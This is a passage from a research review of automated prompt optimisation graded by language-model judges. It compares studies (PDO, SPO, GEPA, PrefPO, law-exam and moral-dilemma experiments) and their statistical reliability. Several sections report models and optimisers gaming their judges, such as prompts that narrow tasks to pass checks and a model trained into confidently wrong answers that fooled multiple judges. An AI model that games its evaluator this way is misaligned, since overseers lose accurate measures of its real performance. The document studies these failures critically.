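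In another incident in the field report, the prompt clearly got worse. A software bug had reversed some of the human decisions, so a contract with missing tax clauses was labelled compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked it wrong because it followed the label. The optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse. The label caused this error, not the judge, but the search has no way to distinguish label errors from judge errors.

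### What new questions can reveal

A common safeguard is to test the final prompt on questions not used in the optimisation. In Wahi's largest test set, of 100 contract-editing cases, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for the search and by 10.5 points on the other 19. Wahi considers this reasonable evidence that the gain generalises, but the gain on the 19 cases amounts to two more passes. The same kind of judge decided both pass rates, and a prompt that exploits a judge's bias towards certain words would do so on new cases too. Wahi's framework distinguishes answers that the optimiser memorised, which new questions can expose, from shortcuts that work only on the first judge, which a second judge can expose.

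Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, measured how much of a judged gain survives on new questions. They used GEPA to rewrite the two prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A wrong answer scored zero. Otherwise the score, from 0 to 1, depended on the citations, and small GPT-5-series models judged whether each source was relevant and supported the claim. GEPA learned from 24 tasks and chose among seven versions using 24 others. Lumer and colleagues then tested the original and winning versions on 500 tasks about different topics:

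| Tasks | Original prompts | Optimised prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 used to choose the winner | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 500 on new topics | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

The judges' scores showed an improvement on the new tasks (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107), but a paper that reported only the first row would have overstated it by a factor of 2.5.

Lumer and colleagues conclude that the shortfall came from using few tasks and a noisy judge to choose the winning prompt, not from memorisation. Nearly half the prompt's words recorded answers to the training tasks, but these notes did not raise the reward, even on the questions they answered.

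A rough calculation supports them. The confidence interval implies that the gain on a single task has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. If GEPA's six new versions had been equally good, the highest-scoring one would have looked about 0.08 better than it was. The actual shortfall was 0.12, which is within the range expected from chance. Some of that chance variation comes from which 24 tasks were chosen, so a perfectly consistent judge would not have removed all of it.

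The form of the judges' feedback also mattered. GEPA normally received separate comments on each aspect of the citations. When Lumer and colleagues replaced these comments with a single overall number, the resulting prompts did worse than the originals on new topics. Averaging three rounds of judging did not improve performance on new topics. The researchers ran each version of the feedback only twice, so this comparison is less certain than the main result.

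### Prompts that narrow the task

An optimiser can also raise a score by making the task narrower than the user intended. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking, and they looked for it in the prompts that TextGrad and PrefPO wrote separately for each of the 148 program-checked tasks in IFEval-Hard.

In each of 15 rounds, PrefPO draws two prompts at random from a pool. GPT-5 compares their outputs against the task's requirements and rewrites the losing prompt, and PrefPO adds the new version to the pool. TextGrad also uses GPT-5, but repeatedly revises a single prompt.

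In one example of hacking, TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences into a demand for exactly 65. The output still passes the check, with a safety margin, but the user can no longer get 50 or 80 sentences. Other prompts banned words that the task allowed. Unlike in the vocabulary case, a program does the checking and the outputs do meet the requirements. The optimiser exploits requirements that leave out much of what the user wants.

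GPT-4.1 read every prompt and flagged those that restricted the output's form more than the requirements did. It also rated each prompt's readability, the level of detail in its instructions and its ease of maintenance, for a total out of 6. PrefPO-Minimal is a variant that tells the optimiser model to change as little as possible.

| | Original prompts | TextGrad | PrefPO | PrefPO-Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
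| Flagged as hacking | 12.8% | 85.8% | 37.2% | 31% |
| Length relative to the original | 1 | 14.7 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Quality rating by GPT-4.1, out of 6 | 5.50 | 2.76 | 5.16 | 5.26 |
| Tasks passed in all 20 runs | – | 84.5% | 82.4% | 75.7% |

TextGrad and PrefPO pass about the same number of tasks, but the prompts they produce are very different. One task asks for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with a set sentence. TextGrad turned it into 4,002 characters of rules, which forbid apostrophes and accented letters and require the model to check the code number of the final character. PrefPO's version has 350 characters. Both prompts pass every time, but the pass rate doesn't measure how a ban on apostrophes affects the poem.

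The hacking result also depends on a judge. GPT-4.1 supplied all the flags, and no human checked them. Singhal and colleagues asked it about each prompt three times and took the majority answer. All three answers agreed for 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's, which shows that GPT-4.1 is consistent but not that it is right. Some flags are doubtful. For example, GPT-4.1 flagged an original prompt for asking for a response in English, although its instructions told it to ignore restrictions that didn't affect the listed requirements.

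The original prompts define the tasks, so they can't be hacking them, and the 12.8% rate at which GPT-4.1 flagged them is in effect a false-alarm rate. If GPT-4.1 raised false alarms equally often on the optimised prompts and missed no real cases, the true rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. The false-alarm rate may well be higher for TextGrad, because its prompts are much longer and the judge examines them line by line. But TextGrad's true rate would be as low as 28% only if GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged about 80% of the TextGrad prompts that don't hack the task. The order of the two methods is therefore probably right, though the size of the difference is uncertain. A preference for GPT-written text is also unlikely to explain the difference, since GPT-5 wrote the prompts for both methods.

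The quality ratings have some human support. Sixteen of the developers' colleagues rated prompts for ten of the tasks without knowing which method had written them. They gave PrefPO's prompts an average of 3.53 and TextGrad's 2.60, while GPT-4.1 gave them 3.77 and 2.77. But the human raters agreed with one another only slightly (0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They and GPT-4.1 also used the same rubric, which lowers a prompt's score for repetition, long lists of prohibitions and instructions to self-check, features that someone who cares only about the pass rate might not mind.

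Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO hacks less because it judges outputs in pairs and rewrites only the losing prompt, which gives bad patterns fewer chances to build up. They did not test either explanation separately. Telling the optimiser model to make minimal changes lowered the flag rate a little further but also reduced the pass rate by 6.7 points.

In their experiments with GPT-4o as the initial judge and optimiser model, upgrading the judge to GPT-5 improved the IFEval-Hard result by 6.1%, while upgrading the optimiser model improved it by 11.5%. These tasks have explicit requirements, so their outputs are probably easier to judge than a legal opinion.

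### Searching with several judges

The optimiser can avoid fitting the prompt to a single judge by searching with several. If one judge gives a phrase ten undeserved points and two others give it none, averaging the three marks cuts its advantage to 3.3 points, and using the lowest mark removes it. Neither rule removes a bias that all the judges share, and Wahi warns that repeatedly optimising against the same panel can bring out their shared mistakes.

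The best evidence on shared mistakes comes from training a model's weights rather than optimising its prompt. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school arithmetic problems and judge its own answers without seeing the answer key, then trained it to produce more answers like the ones it accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy against the answer key stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the pass rate did not become inflated, so the inflation came from the judge's reward and not the training method.

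The new wrong answers also convinced judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of three families, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

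The larger Qwen judges did better than the small one, but training the model still made them much easier to mislead. Even the panel, which was the strictest judge, accepted more than half of the wrong answers after training. Rewarding the model for satisfying the whole panel didn't solve the problem either. Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer assesses how plausible an answer looks, and that different models find similar things plausible.

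These results probably overstate the danger for most prompt optimisers. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, to keep its accuracy low. The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, because those are the only answers the judge can pass by mistake. At 20% accuracy the judge can overstate the score by up to 80 points, and at 90% by at most 10. When the model was allowed to reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only about 9 points. Training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that a prompt may not. However, Zhou found the same pattern without any training when a judge picked the best of several answers to programming and competition mathematics problems, and a prompt optimiser selects in a similar way. The risk is greatest on tasks that the task model usually fails.

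Changing how the judge worked helped more than adding judges. A judge told to recompute the answer while looking at the candidate's answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer first cut this to 1.2%, even with the candidate's answer still in view. Using this version of the judge as the training reward prevented the problem. The method worked because the judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself and then only had to check whether two answers matched. It doesn't carry over easily to open-ended tasks such as writing legal opinions, where two good answers won't match word for word.

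How strict a single judge is can also matter. On the law exams, Elganayni and colleagues found that prompts optimised for a lenient judge did better under a strict judge than prompts optimised for a strict judge did under a lenient one.

### Limiting the search

Another approach is to restrict the changes the optimiser can make. The system in Wahi's field report limits the number of edits and new examples in each round, and simple programs can reject a revision even if a language model approves it. Over roughly fifty rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. They are good at catching broken prompts, but a check that the pass rate hasn't fallen would not have caught the vocabulary preamble, because the preamble raised the pass rate.

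Small edits aren't necessarily safe either. In a counterexample from Wahi's framework, three answers are equally likely and equally worthless, but the judge wrongly gives one of them full marks. A slight change that moves the model towards that answer increases the judge's overestimate, while a large change away from it reduces the overestimate. Likewise, adding one line to a prompt, such as an instruction to use terms the judge scores highly, can do more harm than rewriting the whole prompt.

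The judge's scores can keep rising after the quality they are meant to measure has peaked, so deciding when to stop requires evidence from outside the search. An experimenter can save the best prompt from each round and, after the search, have people or an unrelated judge score a sample of outputs from several of these prompts on new questions. If the optimisation judge's scores keep rising while the independent scores level off or fall, an earlier prompt is probably the better choice. Choosing a prompt by the independent scores makes them part of the search, so the final reported result needs another set of questions that has not been used for any selection.

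## Published comparisons scored by more than one judge

Few studies of prompt optimisation report scores from more than one judge. Some have several judges score the same finished answers, which tests whether the winner depends on the evaluation judge. Others change the optimisation judge and score the resulting prompts with an answer key, which tests whether the search finds better prompts with a different judge. Two studies, one on law exams and one on moral dilemmas, change both judges.

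### PDO and SPO under five judges

To find out whether PDO's lead over SPO on MS MARCO came from using Llama 3.3 70B as both optimisation and evaluation judge, Wu and colleagues drew ten prompts at random from those each method had produced. Four more judges then scored the stored answers from 1 to 5 against the dataset's reference answers:

| Evaluation judge | PDO | SPO | PDO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
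| Llama 3.3 70B (original) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

PDO leads under every judge. Its lead averages 0.15 under the four outside judges, so the Llama judge inflated it only slightly, if at all. The size of the lead is less certain, since it is twice as large under one Claude model as under another.

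It's also hard to tell how much of the lead could be chance, because Wu and colleagues publish their averages with margins of 0.06 to 0.08 but don't say what the margins measure. The smallest lead is more than three standard errors if the margins are standard deviations across the ten prompts, but only about one standard error if the margins are themselves standard errors.

The re-scoring covers one of the four MS MARCO categories, questions that ask for a description. It used a random sample of prompts rather than each method's selected winners. The PDO sample averaged 4.68 under the Llama judge, while PDO's leading prompts averaged 4.61 after 15 rounds in a separate experiment. The sample may therefore have come from the final prompts of repeated runs, but the account of the sampling doesn't make this clear. If it came from everything PDO generated, its scores are weak evidence about the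 prompt a user would get.

Wu and colleagues also compared the Llama judge's marks with people's preferences. They chose 20 questions, five from each category, on which Llama had given the PDO and SPO answers different marks. Ten graduate students, who didn't know which method had produced which answer, picked the answer they preferred. On average, 87% of them preferred the answer that Llama had marked higher.

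This result supports the direction of Llama's verdicts, but it doesn't show which method people prefer, because the researchers selected the questions by Llama's marks and don't report how many favoured PDO. As a rough calculation, if marks only ever differ by one point, a lead of 0.18 means PDO wins 18 more questions per hundred than SPO. If people would reverse 13% of Llama's verdicts, regardless of which method they favour, PDO's net lead falls to about 13. Even if every reversed verdict had favoured PDO, it would stay ahead unless the two answers received different marks on more than 69% of questions. Twenty questions are too few to estimate the 13% precisely, but to overturn the result, people would have to disagree with Llama much more often, or almost only when it favours PDO.

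### Other answers scored by two judges

An older study, *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), had two judges from different companies, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, score all its main comparisons. Its method, BPO, uses a small model to rewrite each user's request before another model answers it. The small model learned from about 14,000 pairs of original and improved requests, built from data on preferred and rejected answers. The judges compared answers to 732 questions from four test sets.

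GPT-4 and Claude agreed on the overall winner in all 28 of the main comparisons when results were averaged over the test sets. Most of these compared BPO with unchanged requests or with models trained on preference data. The closest to a comparison between prompt optimisers was BPO against direct rewriting, which simply asks GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve the request. Each method's score is its percentage of wins over the original requests minus its percentage of losses. BPO scored +22.0 under GPT-4 and +19.3 under Claude, while direct rewriting scored +4.6 and +6.5, so BPO led under both judges but by a smaller margin under Claude.

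On individual test sets, the judges sometimes picked different winners. On a set of 80 questions, GPT-4 preferred a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with BPO to the 70-billion model without it, by 49 to 31. Claude preferred the larger model by 43 to 37, a margin that chance could easily produce. On a set of 200 questions, GPT-4 favoured the 70-billion model over the 7-billion model with BPO by 110 to 80, with ten ties, while Claude favoured the smaller model by 102 to 98.

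These reversals can't be attributed to the judge models alone, because their instructions also differed. GPT-4 was told to ignore length and could declare ties, while Claude was told to give the ranking that most people would give, without ties. Both examples also compare task models of different sizes, so they don't show a reversal between two optimisers. Cheng and colleagues compared BPO with OPRO, but only GPT-4 scored that comparison.

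Agreement can be very high when judges assess factual answers. *User as Code* (2026) compares seven memory systems for personal assistants on two benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers for every system and also judged them, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge all 7,700 answers again. The main rankings stayed the same. On one benchmark, kappa between the two judges ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 across the systems. This agreement is reassuring for similar question-answering tasks, but less so for legal analysis or creative writing, where judges can more easily disagree about what makes an answer good.

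### Giving the search a stronger judge

Wu and colleagues compared PDO, with Llama 3.3 as its optimisation judge, against SPO on 16 BBH tasks, using an answer key for the final score. PDO scored higher on 14 of them. One of the exceptions was Geometric, in which the model must identify the shape that a set of drawing commands produces. Over ten runs, SPO's prompts averaged 65.0% accuracy on this task and PDO's averaged 59.8%. If the published margins are standard deviations across runs, SPO's lead is about 1.6 standard errors.

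PDO had better prompts available than the one it chose. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose from the same candidates, accuracy on Geometric rose to 71.2%. They then measured how often a judge picked the correct answer when two prompts gave different ones:

| Optimisation judge | Geometric | Tracking seven objects | Web of Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
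| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87% | 98% | 99% |

On Geometric, Llama was only slightly better than a coin toss. Suppose prompt A alone is right on 20% of questions and prompt B alone on 10%. If the judge picks the correct answer with probability $a$, A's lead in wins on those questions is

$$(2a-1)(0.20-0.10).$$

The margin is 1.8 percentage points with Llama and 7.4 with Claude. Detecting the smaller margin with equal confidence takes about 17 times as many comparisons. PDO trailed on this task even though its standard BBH run makes 750 comparisons, while SPO's default settings use 60 judge calls.

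With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge guiding the search, PDO's prompts overtook SPO's on Geometric at every budget of judge calls tested. The prompts were scored against an answer key, so the improvement came from the stronger judge leading PDO to a better prompt, not from Claude favouring prompts it had helped to select.

The new ranking may not be fair to SPO. Wu and colleagues describe SPO's default settings but don't say whether it also received Claude as its judge. If SPO kept the Llama judge, the new ranking compares PDO with a good judge to SPO with a poor one. A fair comparison would run both methods with both judges and score all four sets of prompts with the answer key.

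When two prompts give the same answer, PDO's judge compares their reasoning instead, and Wu and colleagues found these verdicts less reliable. For these comparisons, they tried giving the winner 0.7 of a win and the loser 0.3, instead of the usual one and zero. Across six tasks, this generally led the search to better prompts sooner. Giving less weight to the kinds of verdicts a cheap judge is bad at may therefore provide some of the benefit of a stronger judge.

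### When a stronger judge did not help SPO

Xiang and colleagues varied SPO's optimisation judge on Navigate, a BBH task about whether a series of movements returns to its starting point. An answer key again provided the final score, here F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The columns show three task models:

| Optimisation judge | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Haiku |
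|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 91.3 | 82.7 | 62.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.0 | 86.8 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.5 | 94.2 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, first published set | 97.8 | 90.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, second published set | 97.2 | 86.7 | 89.7 |

The last two rows supposedly describe the same set-up, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the prompts and GPT-4o-mini judging. But the first of these rows is identical to the results listed elsewhere for GPT-4o-mini as the optimiser model, so the second is probably correct. Whichever row is correct, the average across the task models was lowest with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, which is probably the strongest of the three judges.

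The choice of judge would also have changed SPO's rank among the optimisers. SPO came first in the main comparison on this task, scoring 97.2 with GPT-4o-mini as both judge and task model. PromptBreeder, OPRO and PromptAgent, which all learn from labels, scored between 95.7 and 96.3. SPO's scores with the other two judges, 95.0 and 94.5, would have put it fourth of six.

One reason a better judge may not help is that SPO's judge sees answers to only three questions. If the task model gets 91% of questions right, all three answers will be correct about three-quarters of the time, and the judge must then choose on something other than correctness. This can't explain the result for Claude 3 Haiku, whose accuracy started much lower. The results may also be due to chance, since a search that depends on three questions could end very differently if repeated.

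The Geometric and Navigate results don't necessarily conflict. Wu and colleagues had evidence that Llama often picked the wrong answer on Geometric, and switching to Claude corrected this. Xiang and colleagues report no comparable measure of judge accuracy on Navigate. The two results suggest measuring how often a judge picks the correct answer on the task before paying for a stronger one.

### Law-exam prompts under two judges

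Elganayni and colleagues ran the most informative published test, varying both the optimisation judge and the evaluation judge. For each of four task models, ProTeGi produced one prompt using feedback from DeepSeek-V3 and another using feedback from Qwen3-32B. Both judges then scored both prompts on 2,541 law-exam questions.

In the table, "DeepSeek prompt" means the prompt optimised with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, and "Qwen prompt" means the one optimised with Qwen3-32B. The last column is the sum of each judge's preference for the prompt it helped to optimise over the other.

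| Task model | DeepSeek judge: DeepSeek prompt | DeepSeek judge: Qwen prompt | Qwen judge: DeepSeek prompt | Qwen judge: Qwen prompt | Own-judge advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.67 | 53.44 | 54.22 | 57.36 | −0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.57 | 59.28 | 61.99 | 65.19 | +2.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.64 | 66.84 | 67.38 | 70.68 | +4.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.58 | 68.67 | 68.77 | 69.74 | −5.12 |

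The judges disagree about which prompt is better only for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek scores its own prompt 0.80 points higher and Qwen scores its own 3.30 points higher, which gives the 4.10 in the last column. If a paper had used only one of these judges, the winner it reported would have depended on which one it used. But DeepSeek's 0.80-point difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the two prompts could be tied by DeepSeek's scoring, or the Qwen prompt could be slightly ahead.

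For the other three task models, the Qwen prompt scores higher under both judges. Five of the eight differences in the table exceed five standard errors, and all five favour the Qwen prompt. The remaining three are at most about 1.5 standard errors.

Two values in the last column are positive and two are negative, and they average 0.2. All four would be positive if judges consistently favoured prompts optimised for them. The largest positive and negative values are each more than four standard errors from zero, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain them. The own-judge advantage isn't large and consistent in this experiment, but with only four task models and such large variation, the data can't rule out an average advantage of a few points.

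The judges disagree more clearly about which task model is better. With the DeepSeek prompts, the DeepSeek judge puts gpt-oss-120b ahead of Qwen3-235B by 5.06 points, while the Qwen judge puts Qwen3-235B ahead by 1.39. With the Qwen prompts, both orders reverse. The DeepSeek judge puts Qwen3-235B ahead by 1.83 points, and the Qwen judge puts gpt-oss-120b ahead by 0.94. The order depends on both the judge and the prompt, and neither judge consistently favours one of these models, so the scores don't show a consistent family preference.

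Elganayni and colleagues also optimised a prompt for Qwen3-32B using three judges at once, taking the lowest of their marks for each answer. The new prompt beat the benchmark's original by 0.79 points under the same three-judge score and by 0.99 under Qwen alone, but lost by 0.78 under DeepSeek. All three differences are small relative to their sampling error, so the most cautious reading is that this optimisation had no clear effect. A paper reporting only the Qwen score could have presented it as a modest improvement.

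### Whether to optimise with a lenient judge

Elganayni and colleagues advise optimising with a lenient judge, here Qwen3-32B, because the resulting prompts transfer better to a strict one. Their main evidence is that prompts optimised with Qwen as judge gained an average of 6.66 points over the original prompt when DeepSeek scored them, while prompts optimised with DeepSeek as judge gained 3.07 when Qwen scored them.

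These gains are on two different judges' scales, so they aren't directly comparable. Averaging the published gains over the four task models separates the effect of the prompt from that of the judge:

| | DeepSeek judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain of the DeepSeek prompts | 4.22 | 3.07 |
| Average gain of the Qwen prompts | 6.66 | 5.73 |

The scale is the same within each column. The Qwen prompts gain 2.4 points more than the DeepSeek prompts under the DeepSeek judge and 2.7 points more under the Qwen judge. The DeepSeek judge scores the same prompts about one point higher than the Qwen judge does. Of the 3.6-point difference that Elganayni and colleagues interpret as unequal transfer, about 2.5 points therefore come from the Qwen prompts gaining more under both judges, and about 1 point from the difference in scales.

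The wording of the prompts fits this interpretation. DeepSeek's feedback led to prohibitions and instructions about particular legal cases, such as how to treat one type of business partnership for tax purposes. Qwen's feedback led to more general advice, such as identifying the kind of question before choosing a structure for the answer. The DeepSeek prompts usually lost under both judges, which suggests that they were overfitted to the training questions. Elganayni and colleagues describe them as overfitted to their judge, but in that case they should have done well under that judge and badly under the other.

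The results therefore give reasonable support for using Qwen feedback on this benchmark, but only weak support for lenient judges in general, because DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B differ in size, training and the feedback they write as well as in how generously they mark. Each condition had only one optimisation run, with one random seed, so the published standard errors reflect variation across test questions but not across ProTeGi runs. Averaged over both judges, the Qwen prompt scored higher for all four task models. If the two kinds of feedback were equally good and the four results independent, one or the other would win all four about one time in eight.

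Testing leniency itself would require several lenient and several strict judges, or one judge model with lenient and strict instructions. The second design is practical because changing the instructions can greatly alter a judge's leniency, as the comparison of ten reasoning models showed. Each condition would also need several runs.

Agreement between these two judges doesn't prove that the answers became legally better, because both could have rewarded extra detail more than a law examiner would. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new ones more detailed and legally plausible, but all ten were also longer. Their review can't show what happened on typical questions.

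### Moral-dilemma prompts under two judges

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, ran a similar experiment with prompts for reasoning about everyday moral dilemmas. They started from a prompt that tells the model to name the people affected, consider the consequences and state what is uncertain. A TextGrad-style optimiser then improved it in two runs, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the task model in both runs, but the optimisation judge was Haiku in one and Grok 4.1 Fast in the other.

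They tested both prompts on four task models with 100 dilemmas. Haiku and Grok each counted the affected parties named in the same stored answers:

| Task model | Haiku judge: Haiku prompt | Haiku judge: Grok prompt | Grok judge: Haiku prompt | Grok judge: Grok prompt | Own-judge advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.24 | 6.90 | 6.21 | 6.95 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.22 | 6.57 | 5.42 | 6.11 | 0.34 |
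| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.61 | 7.82 | 6.04 | 8.03 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.92 | 7.15 | 6.41 | 6.64 | 0.00 |

The Grok prompt leads under both judges for every task model. The own-judge advantage here is never negative and averages 0.30 affected parties. Cooper and Velásquez think optimisation produced a Haiku prompt that exploited Haiku's generous counting. The same numbers could arise if Grok counted generously for the prompt it had helped to optimise. Grok was both an optimisation judge and an evaluation judge, so distinguishing these explanations would require a third judge from another company.

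The Grok prompt may lead simply because it tells the model to name at least six affected parties, while the Haiku prompt asks for at least five. The score that guided the search gave no credit beyond four, so this difference may have little to do with the judge's feedback. If both judges favour the Grok prompt for its longer lists, their agreement doesn't show that it produces better moral reasoning. Cooper and Velásquez recommend choosing an optimisation judge from a different company than the task model, but one run with each judge is weak evidence for a general rule.

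Their experiments also show why a second judge should score stored answers instead of newly generated ones. In the main experiment, about 30% of GPT-5.4 nano's answers under a standard step-by-step prompt named at most one affected party, and about 72% acknowledged no uncertainty. When they ran the same prompt a day later on 30 of the dilemmas, both rates were zero. They suspect the provider had updated the model, though the second sample was small. If a different judge had scored only the second set of answers, the improvement could easily have been mistaken for a difference between judges. Elganayni and colleagues don't say whether their two judges scored the same law-exam answers, so changes in the answers could account for some of the disagreement between those judges.

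## Ruling out chance and unequal set-ups

A change of judge is only one possible reason why two experiments rank the same optimisers differently. The experiments may have used different questions, search budgets, optimiser models or task models, and even an exact repeat of a search can produce a better or worse prompt. Tasks with an answer key show how much these other causes matter, because their final scores don't depend on a judge.

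### A close race with an answer key

PrefPO averaged 0.875 over nine BBH tasks, against 0.873 for MIPROv2 and 0.870 for GEPA. Singhal and colleagues ran every method ten times on each task, and most differences between the top methods on individual tasks were within one standard deviation.

The published spreads are large enough that chance could reverse this order. If the tasks vary independently, the score from a single run across all nine has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for PrefPO and 0.9 for MIPROv2. If PrefPO's true lead were 0.2 points, MIPROv2 would still finish ahead about 45% of the time with one run each. With ten runs each, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.5 points, which is still more than twice the gap.

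The order also depends on the choice of tasks. It reverses when the questions about ambiguous pronouns are excluded, and GEPA then scores 0.892, MIPROv2 0.885 and PrefPO 0.882. PrefPO beats GEPA by 12.0 points on the pronoun questions, while MIPROv2 beats PrefPO by 9.7 points on film recommendations. Both gaps exceed three standard errors, so the methods probably do have different strengths, which happen to balance out over these nine tasks.

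### Different winners on different task models

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers on eight task models, using a test set of 559 chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move matched the reference solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the optimiser model throughout, and each combination ran three times. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved for four of the task models and three of the optimisers. SIMBA compares a model's successful and failed attempts, then adds rules or worked examples to the prompt.

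| Task model | Original prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | 30.1 | prompt unchanged |

GEPA had the highest average for four task models and SIMBA for three, while no optimiser beat the original prompt on GPT-5.6 Luna. GEPA beat MIPROv2 by 1.8 points on DeepSeek but lost to it by 6.0 on Flash Lite, so an experiment with only one of these task models would rank the two optimisers differently depending on which it used. The DeepSeek gap amounts to ten puzzles, so a different set of puzzles could erase it, but the Flash Lite gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

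Worked examples probably explain most of the Flash Lite result. Two simpler optimisers that only add examples to the prompt also raised Flash Lite's score by more than six points. One of them cut GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 8.5 points, so the same kind of prompt can help one model and harm another.

Lesort and colleagues used each optimiser's recommended settings, so the methods did not have equal computing budgets. They also ran many significance tests without correcting for how many they ran. The optimiser changed the prompt in at least one run in 43 combinations, and 14 of these showed a significant improvement, compared with about two expected by chance alone.

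Optimisation can also change how the task models rank. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) ranked five models before and after optimising a separate prompt for each. On grade-school arithmetic, the two rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.11, where 1 means the same order). They did not repeat the optimisation, so some of this change may be due to chance.

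### Unequal search budgets

An optimiser can also win because it tried more prompts. To find out how much elaborate methods add, *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) compares them with a simple search. The search shows a language model a few random training examples, asks it for a prompt, tests that prompt on a small validation set, and keeps it if it beats the current best. It never analyses errors or revises an earlier prompt.

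With GPT-4.1-mini as both task model and optimiser model, the simple search and GEPA each averaged 61.14 over six benchmarks, while MIPROv2 averaged 56.85. The simple search used an average of 1,761 rollouts per benchmark and GEPA used 3,936, where a rollout is either one run of the system on one example or one call to write a prompt.

| Benchmark | GEPA score | Simple search score | GEPA rollouts | Simple search rollouts |
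|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 65.00 | 59.00 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| HoVer (fact checking) | 49.67 | 54.67 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 49.83 | 51.53 | 3,593 | 620 |
| PUPA (privacy) | 90.10 | 94.09 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 48.00 | 48.00 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 64.21 | 59.52 | 1,839 | 620 |

On HoVer, the ranking depended on the budget. The simple search scored 45.67 with 620 rollouts, four points behind GEPA, and 54.67 with 7,068, five points ahead. Chen used the larger run in the main comparison because 620 rollouts were clearly too few. With the smaller run, GEPA would have led the overall average by 1.5 points. But a larger budget also raised the simple search to 63.67 on HotpotQA, and the main comparison doesn't include that gain. These are single runs, and Chen presents them as evidence about cost and performance,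 not as a settled ranking.

More search can also make the final prompt worse. When Chen tripled the budget on LiveBench-Math, validation accuracy rose but test accuracy fell. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, a 2026 study of two optimisers, one run gained 15.6 points on the questions used to select the prompt and lost 3.2 on new ones. The ranking of two methods can therefore reverse between validation and test, even though both scores come from an answer key.

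Some comparisons give methods both unequal budgets and unequal chances to win. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) gave its own method 20 full passes over the validation set and gave GEPA 30. It tested two variants of its method, and one of them came first in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. If the two variants and GEPA were equally good and had no other competitors, one of the variants would come first about two-thirds of the time.

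Giving optimisers a common limit helps, but it doesn't make their budgets identical. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) gives GEPA, MIPROv2 and a third optimiser the same ceiling on task evaluations. However, GEPA can exceed it at the end of a round, and the count for MIPROv2 leaves out the calls that write its prompts. Reporting the actual number of calls and tokens would show whether such differences are large enough to matter.

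### Prompts fitted to one task model

Researchers sometimes optimise a prompt on one task model and test it on another. If the ranking then changes, the prompt may simply fit the new model less well.

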